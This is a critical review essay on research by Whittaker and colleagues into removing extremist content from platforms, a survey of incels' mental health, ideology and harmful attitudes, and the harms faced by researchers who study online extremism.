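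In their December 2025 article, Whittaker and Craanen begin by accepting that removing extremist content reduces its reach. When 20 channels that YouTube had banned moved to BitChute, a smaller video site, they generally drew far fewer views there.

They next argue that the people who follow a group to its new home are likely to be the most committed, and now hear fewer dissenting voices. J.M. Berger and Jonathon Morgan warned of this in 2015 about Islamic State's remaining supporters on Twitter. Surveys of neo-Nazi forums have found that members overestimate how many people share their views, and that the error grows with time spent there. Supporters can also come to see a suspended account as a sign of loyalty.

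Whittaker and Craanen then argue that removal pushes extremists to adapt. Groups have spread across more services, including some that are hard to moderate or do not hand over data to the police. That could deprive investigators of the careless mistakes they depend on. Lloyd Gunton, for example, was caught after he asked his Instagram followers, "Cardiff, are you ready for our terror?" before his planned attack.

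The evidence gets weaker with each step. Removal clearly reduces reach. It is uncertain whether removal makes the remaining supporters more dangerous, and Whittaker and Craanen admit that a causal link from echo chambers to political violence is hard to show. Researchers use the term "echo chamber" loosely, and data connecting online groups to offline acts are scarce and noisy. One study the article cites found that people were generally less abusive on Gettr, a politically uniform network, than on Twitter, where they argued with opponents. The same study also linked Gettr to the 2023 insurrection in Brasília. On adaptation, the article gives no figures showing that plots have become more successful since platforms began removing more content. It relies on the earlier, uncertain finding about social media and failed plots.

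The case for removal is therefore stronger than the emphasis on unintended consequences in the article's title might suggest. If deletion halves the number of people a group reaches, those who remain would have to become twice as dangerous, on average, for the overall risk to stay the same. Removal can also be worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent an attack. Whittaker has never defended leaving footage of the Christchurch killings online, and he and Craanen want platforms to keep deleting illegal material.

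### The BitChute case

Their proposal applies to legal material on platforms willing to cooperate. They illustrate it with BitChute, which Ray Vahey set up in Britain in 2017 in response to what he saw as censorship by the large platforms. In 2020 three organisations reported alarming amounts of extremist content there, including official videos from banned terrorist groups. Since then BitChute has removed all the terrorist content that Tech Against Terrorism has reported to it, and Ofcom has described its dealings with the company as constructive, but a great deal of racist and antisemitic material remains on the platform.

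Whittaker and Craanen fear that a much stricter policy would drive BitChute's users to more dangerous platforms. After the social network Parler went offline following the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, many Trump supporters moved to channels where violent extremists were trying to recruit them. Anyone, including the police, can watch BitChute's videos, and Whittaker and Craanen expect the company to comply with court orders.

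They suggest that BitChute change its ranking system, which puts videos with many views, likes and subscribers at the top of the page. The platform could leave borderline videos out of recommendations, rank them lower, or hide them only from certain users, such as younger ones. It should tell people when it does this, which would distinguish the practice from "shadow banning", or hiding someone's posts without their knowledge. It could also promote fact-checks and messages that challenge extremist claims.

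If users' own choices matter more than recommendations, as the YouTube research suggests, downranking would have little effect on committed extremists, who can search for what they want. This is partly intended, since the proposal aims to reduce casual exposure while keeping committed extremists where investigators can see them. But the article is inconsistent about like-minded communities. It treats them as a danger on closed services, yet suggests that BitChute's political uniformity may limit hostility between users, and then recommends introducing opposing views to make the platform less uniform.

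Whittaker and Craanen call the case "somewhat hypothetical" and accept that BitChute might refuse. Vahey founded the site partly in protest at YouTube's use of algorithms to make some videos harder to find, so downranking would be an awkward policy for it. Users who think someone is trying to manipulate them may also hold their views more firmly. Whittaker and Craanen also do not assume that helping the police is always good, since police have abused such powers, often against vulnerable groups. The benefit to investigators would also depend on careless plotters using BitChute, and they do not estimate how many do.

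## Studies of incels and of the researchers who study extremism

Whittaker's earlier studies relied on court records, news reports and automated accounts, but for his research on incels, he and two psychologists questioned incels directly. A Canadian woman coined the term "involuntary celibate" in 1997, when she wanted to create a space for men and women struggling to find a partner. Today's subculture is male and far more hostile. Many members accept the "black pill", the belief that their looks and genes have permanently shut them out of relationships. After attacks in California in 2014 and in Toronto and Tallahassee in 2018, security agencies began to treat incels as a possible terrorist threat.

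*Predicting harm among incels (involuntary celibates)* (Whittaker, Costello and Thomas, 2024) surveyed 561 men, 199 in Britain and 362 in the United States. Most earlier research had analysed incel forums, where a small minority writes most of the posts. The Commission for Countering Extremism, a Home Office-funded body that advises the British government, paid for the study and published it on 15 February 2024. According to the research group's page at Swansea University, the Commission neither designed the study nor controlled the data.

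### How the survey worked

The researchers recruited participants through social media, podcasts and incel forums. Volunteers had to confirm that they were adult incels living in one of the two countries. Each could claim £20 or $20 from an outside company, which kept their names from the researchers and never saw their answers. Because many incels feared misuse of their details, participants could instead give the money to a men's health charity, and 126 did. The researchers and the payment company removed 103 duplicate or careless submissions, 15.5% of the total.

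The questionnaire included standard screening tests for depression and anxiety, with shorter scales for loneliness, sensitivity to rejection and autistic traits. To measure ideology, the researchers asked participants whether incels share a worldview, suffer discrimination and have enemies such as feminists. They also asked about the "80/20 rule", the claim that 80% of women desire only 20% of men. The networking questions covered seven channels, from anonymous forums to in-person meetings. Participants reported how long they spent on each, how many incels they interacted with there and how often they came across radical people or material.

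The survey's measure of "harm" combined six attitudes and tendencies: dwelling angrily on past slights, planning revenge, taking anger out on third parties, hostility to women, belief in rape myths, and willingness to justify violence against people who harm incels. The survey had no question about whether respondents had committed violence.

### What the men reported

Participants were 26 on average; 42% were people of colour, half lived with parents or grandparents, and 18% were neither working nor studying. On mental health screening tests, 39% had moderately severe depression or worse and 43% had at least moderate anxiety. About one in five had thought about suicide nearly every day for two weeks (the authors corrected the report's original figure of one in three). Nearly a third scored high enough on the autism questionnaire for a doctor to consider a referral.

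The men scored slightly left of centre on ten policy questions, but they ranked "the political left" as their second-greatest enemy, after feminists. Whittaker and his co-authors suggest that participants may have taken the phrase to mean people well to the left of themselves. In the past year, 18% of the men had communicated with another incel in person. This fits Whittaker's earlier finding that extremists seldom operate only online, but he and his co-authors suspect that many of these contacts were people the men already knew.

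Of the incels surveyed, 5.5% said violence against people who harm incels was often justified, and 19% said it was sometimes justified. The researchers call these rates alarming, but they also cite a survey in which 20% of the American public thought violence was at least sometimes justified. The two surveys are hard to compare because the incel survey did not define "harm", so one man might have had a beating in mind and another an insult. Thomas later told MPs that the question was about defending an incel from a violent attack, which is much narrower than its actual wording. The researchers explain that it was one of the few questions on the subject for which they could get ethical approval.

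The 31 men who answered "often" stood out mainly for planning revenge and for misogyny. They also chose the right-wing option on 60% of the policy questions, compared with 45% for everyone else.

### Mental health, ideology and networking compared

The main finding was that mental health and ideology each predicted harmful attitudes about twice as strongly as networking did. In *The Dual Pathways Hypothesis of Incel Harm*, Costello, Whittaker and Thomas (2025) analysed the same survey in more detail. They first compared the three predictors alone, then added personality, politics, autistic traits, childhood bullying and abuse, and how desirable a partner each man thought he was.

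| Predictor | Alone with the other two | With the added factors |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Poor mental health | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Networking | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The first figure means that men who scored one standard deviation higher on ideology scored about 0.38 standard deviations higher on harm, if the other two predictors were equal. Together, the three predictors accounted for a third of the variation in harm.

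The comparison probably favors ideology over networking. The ideology score includes seeing women and feminists as enemies, and the harm score includes hostility to women, so the two would be related almost by definition. Networking has no such overlap with harm. The analysis also covered only the 377 men who had been in contact with other incels in the past year, so it compares heavier with lighter users of incel networks and cannot show how much the internet contributed to their becoming incels. Thomas told MPs that by the time men join a forum, they have probably already picked up the ideology from social media.

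Some evidence supports the study's interpretation. The study measured networking by its total amount, which predicted harm much better than an average across platforms. How long a man had spent in the community did not predict harm. The study also cites research on an incel forum where people who posted more did not use more misogynistic language, which suggests that members arrive misogynistic. Among men who are already incels, spending more time with other incels therefore seems to make a small difference at most.

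The result for mental health is less secure than the 2024 report suggested, because its coefficient fell by about two fifths once the researchers took personality and background into account. The 2024 report also says that poor mental health leads to stronger belief in incel ideology and vice versa. A survey taken at one time can show that the two are correlated, but not that either causes the other, a limitation the researchers acknowledge in the 2025 article.

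### The dual pathways

In the 2025 article, Costello and colleagues propose that incels arrive at harmful attitudes by two main routes. The first starts with right-wing politics and the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. They suggest that men on this route may be driven by entitlement and a wish to dominate. The second starts with autistic traits, childhood bullying or abuse, and a low opinion of one's worth as a partner, which are linked to harmful attitudes through poor mental health and incel ideology. A man can be on both routes. They stress that autistic people are no more likely than others to commit violent crime.

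If this is right, the men don't all need the same help. The authors suggest training in social and dating skills, therapy for distorted beliefs, and contact with former incels, whom current incels may trust more than outsiders.

The statistical support for the model is fairly weak. The researchers' predicted model fitted the data poorly, so they added links that the software indicated would improve the fit. One runs directly from the dark triad to harm, and is a large part of what makes the first route distinct. Another treats childhood bullying as a predictor of autistic traits, which makes little sense as a causal claim. A model adjusted this way will fit the data used to adjust it. The researchers did not register their predictions in advance, citing the sensitivity of the work, and they do not share the data because they promised participants they wouldn't. The two pathways are therefore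 a hypothesis that needs testing on new people, and the researchers describe them as an early step in building a theory.

Nobody outside the team seems to have run such a test yet. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *The psychology of incels*, builds on the model but treats the pathways as two kinds of risk that can vary in degree, because the survey cannot show a sequence of development. He presents no new data but predicts that distress and exclusion will be more closely tied to self-harm, and misogynistic grievance to harming others.

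There are also doubts about who took part. The men were volunteers, and 13% of them (22% of the British men) said they were single by choice, which is odd in a sample of involuntary celibates. The administrator of the largest incel forum sent members a link to the survey. Critics had accused another team of risking collusion by making the same administrator a co-author. Costello and colleagues reply that the administrator had no say in their study and did not know their hypotheses. They accept that participants may have hidden or exaggerated their views, and recommend reading the survey alongside studies of what incels post.

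### Whether incels are a counter-terrorism matter

The Commission for Countering Extremism drew a firmer conclusion than the researchers had. Its *'Incels' need mental health support rather than a counter terrorism intervention* (2024) said that the answer to the incel phenomenon lay closer to mental health support than to counter-terrorism. Robin Simcox, the Commissioner, said that a counter-terrorism approach was "not often going to be the most appropriate response", but that the authorities must always hear about a risk of violence. Swansea University (2024) said only that the results suggested alternatives to counter-terrorism measures.

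The survey did not test any intervention, so it cannot show which kind works. The press release's title also leaves out ideology, which predicted harm at least as well as mental health. The two approaches also partly overlap. Prevent, the British programme for stopping people from being drawn into terrorism, can offer support tailored to the individual, and Whittaker and his co-authors recommended that this include psychological help for incels. Prevent received 77 incel referrals in the year to March 2022, 1.2% of the total. Specialist panels took on 23 of the 34 that reached them, the highest share for any recognised movement.

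Whittaker, Thomas and Costello discussed the survey with the Women and Equalities Committee on 15 May 2024 (*Oral evidence*, 2024). Whittaker warned that his team's question about violence was not a good proxy for radicalisation. He put the number of mass-casualty incel attacks at around half a dozen, and said there was "a bit of a moral panic" about terrorism but good reason to worry about online harassment and abuse. He also thought that focusing on incels could distract from the misogyny that runs through nearly every extremist movement and society at large.

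He was pessimistic about remedies. He said that twenty years of attempts to talk people out of extremism had produced very little evidence of success, and that one-to-one therapy has a better record but costs too much to offer widely. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 report's suggestion that a credible messenger could undermine belief in the 80/20 rule. He also thought that removing incel material would not solve the problem. Avoiding a "securitised" approach might work better for many incels, he thought, but he accepted that occasional attacks made some security role necessary.

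MPs also asked him about algorithms. He described an unfinished review of about 50 studies, which had found little sign that platforms amplify illegal content but clear evidence that they amplify legal but harmful material. In a couple of the studies, incel videos came to dominate a user's feed after a few clicks. However, most sites where incels gather have no recommendation algorithm, and he pointed out that their users are toxic even without one. He avoided the word "grooming" because most people seek out extremist material themselves, an argument he had already made about Islamic State's supporters.

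His co-authors focused on psychology. Thomas, a therapist who treats incels, said they were primarily a danger to themselves, but that he worried more about men with dark personality traits and right-wing views than about autistic men. Costello said closing incel forums might confirm members' belief that society does not want to hear from them.

### Harm to researchers

For the REASSURE project, Pearson and colleagues, including Whittaker, interviewed 39 researchers of online extremism at universities and think tanks in Europe and North America. A third reported no harm from their work beyond what any job might cause. Two thirds described some harm, and more than half said it was significant. Almost half had not known about the risks before they started.

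Some of the harm came from the content. One man found it strange that he could be looking at pictures of corpses on his phone and, seconds later, holding his baby. A 2014 study of journalists had indicated that viewing violence on a screen can do lasting damage. Journalists who more often handled footage sent in by the public had more symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress.

Extremists also targeted researchers directly, abusing them and publishing their personal details. Nine interviewees had received death threats, some of them credible. Women and researchers of colour faced particular kinds of attack. Junior researchers reported the most harm, and protecting themselves by staying off social media and refusing interviews put their careers at risk.

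The interviews cannot show how common such harm is across the field. The authors also belong to the community they studied, which may have made interviewees more open but gives them and their interviewees a stake in better support. Credible death threats are a serious problem even if they are rare.

More than half the interviewees turned to other researchers for help, because they felt that only people in the field would understand. Some did not want to expose even a therapist to descriptions of beheading videos. Few institutions offered adequate training or care, and many researchers devised their own ways of coping, some of which did not seem healthy in the long run. Pearson and colleagues called for formal training and support, designed with researchers and drawing on what newsrooms, technology companies and aid agencies already do. They planned to follow the report with safety guidelines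 for the field.

In *Catch 22*, Whittaker, Pearson and colleagues (2025) used the same interviews to examine ethics committees, which universities set up to prevent research from causing harm. Eleven of the 39 interviewees had not obtained ethical approval for their work, and another seven described their online activity as "hobby research" that did not need it. Only about half of those who had applied for approval had to consider their own welfare. One interviewee had analysed illegal Islamic State propaganda for a master's degree without going through an ethics process or getting advice on welfare from a supervisor.

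The "catch" is that researchers want protection but fear that a better-informed committee would block their work. Several believed that their institution cared more about its reputation than about them. Whittaker and colleagues recommend ethical guidelines written for online work and ongoing contact between committees and researchers, for example by inviting committee members to seminars. Better-informed committees might turn down fewer projects out of ignorance, but this would help little where the main concern is the university's reputation, since a committee that understands the risks may become more cautious.

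### Who should be responsible

By October 2026 the argument had moved from whether the harms exist to who should deal with them. In an article for VOX-Pol, Pearson, Mattheis, Whittaker and Conway argue that researchers and institutions share the responsibility, but that how it should be divided is increasingly contested. They cite two studies from 2024 that also found poor support for early-career researchers. One, on Americans who work with harmful online content, argues that the problem is structural and that individuals cannot solve it alone.

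In 2024, the criminologist Simon Cottee cited REASSURE as evidence that younger researchers show "a seeming lack of psychological resilience" and don't have the nerve for offline research. Pearson and her co-authors reply that such remarks discourage people from admitting they have been harmed and keep some scholars out of the field, often those who already face the most abuse. Some interviewees had said that a culture of "macho bravado" made them afraid of looking weak.

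This reply addresses the effects of Cottee's claim more than its truth. But the interviews don't support the claim, because they did not compare younger researchers with earlier generations, and receiving a death threat doesn't show how resilient someone is. Pearson and her co-authors also point out that most academics publish under their own names and have to be available to students in person, whereas police analysts and content moderators are mostly anonymous. Universities that copy the safeguards from those jobs would therefore still need to protect staff whom extremists can easily identify and find.
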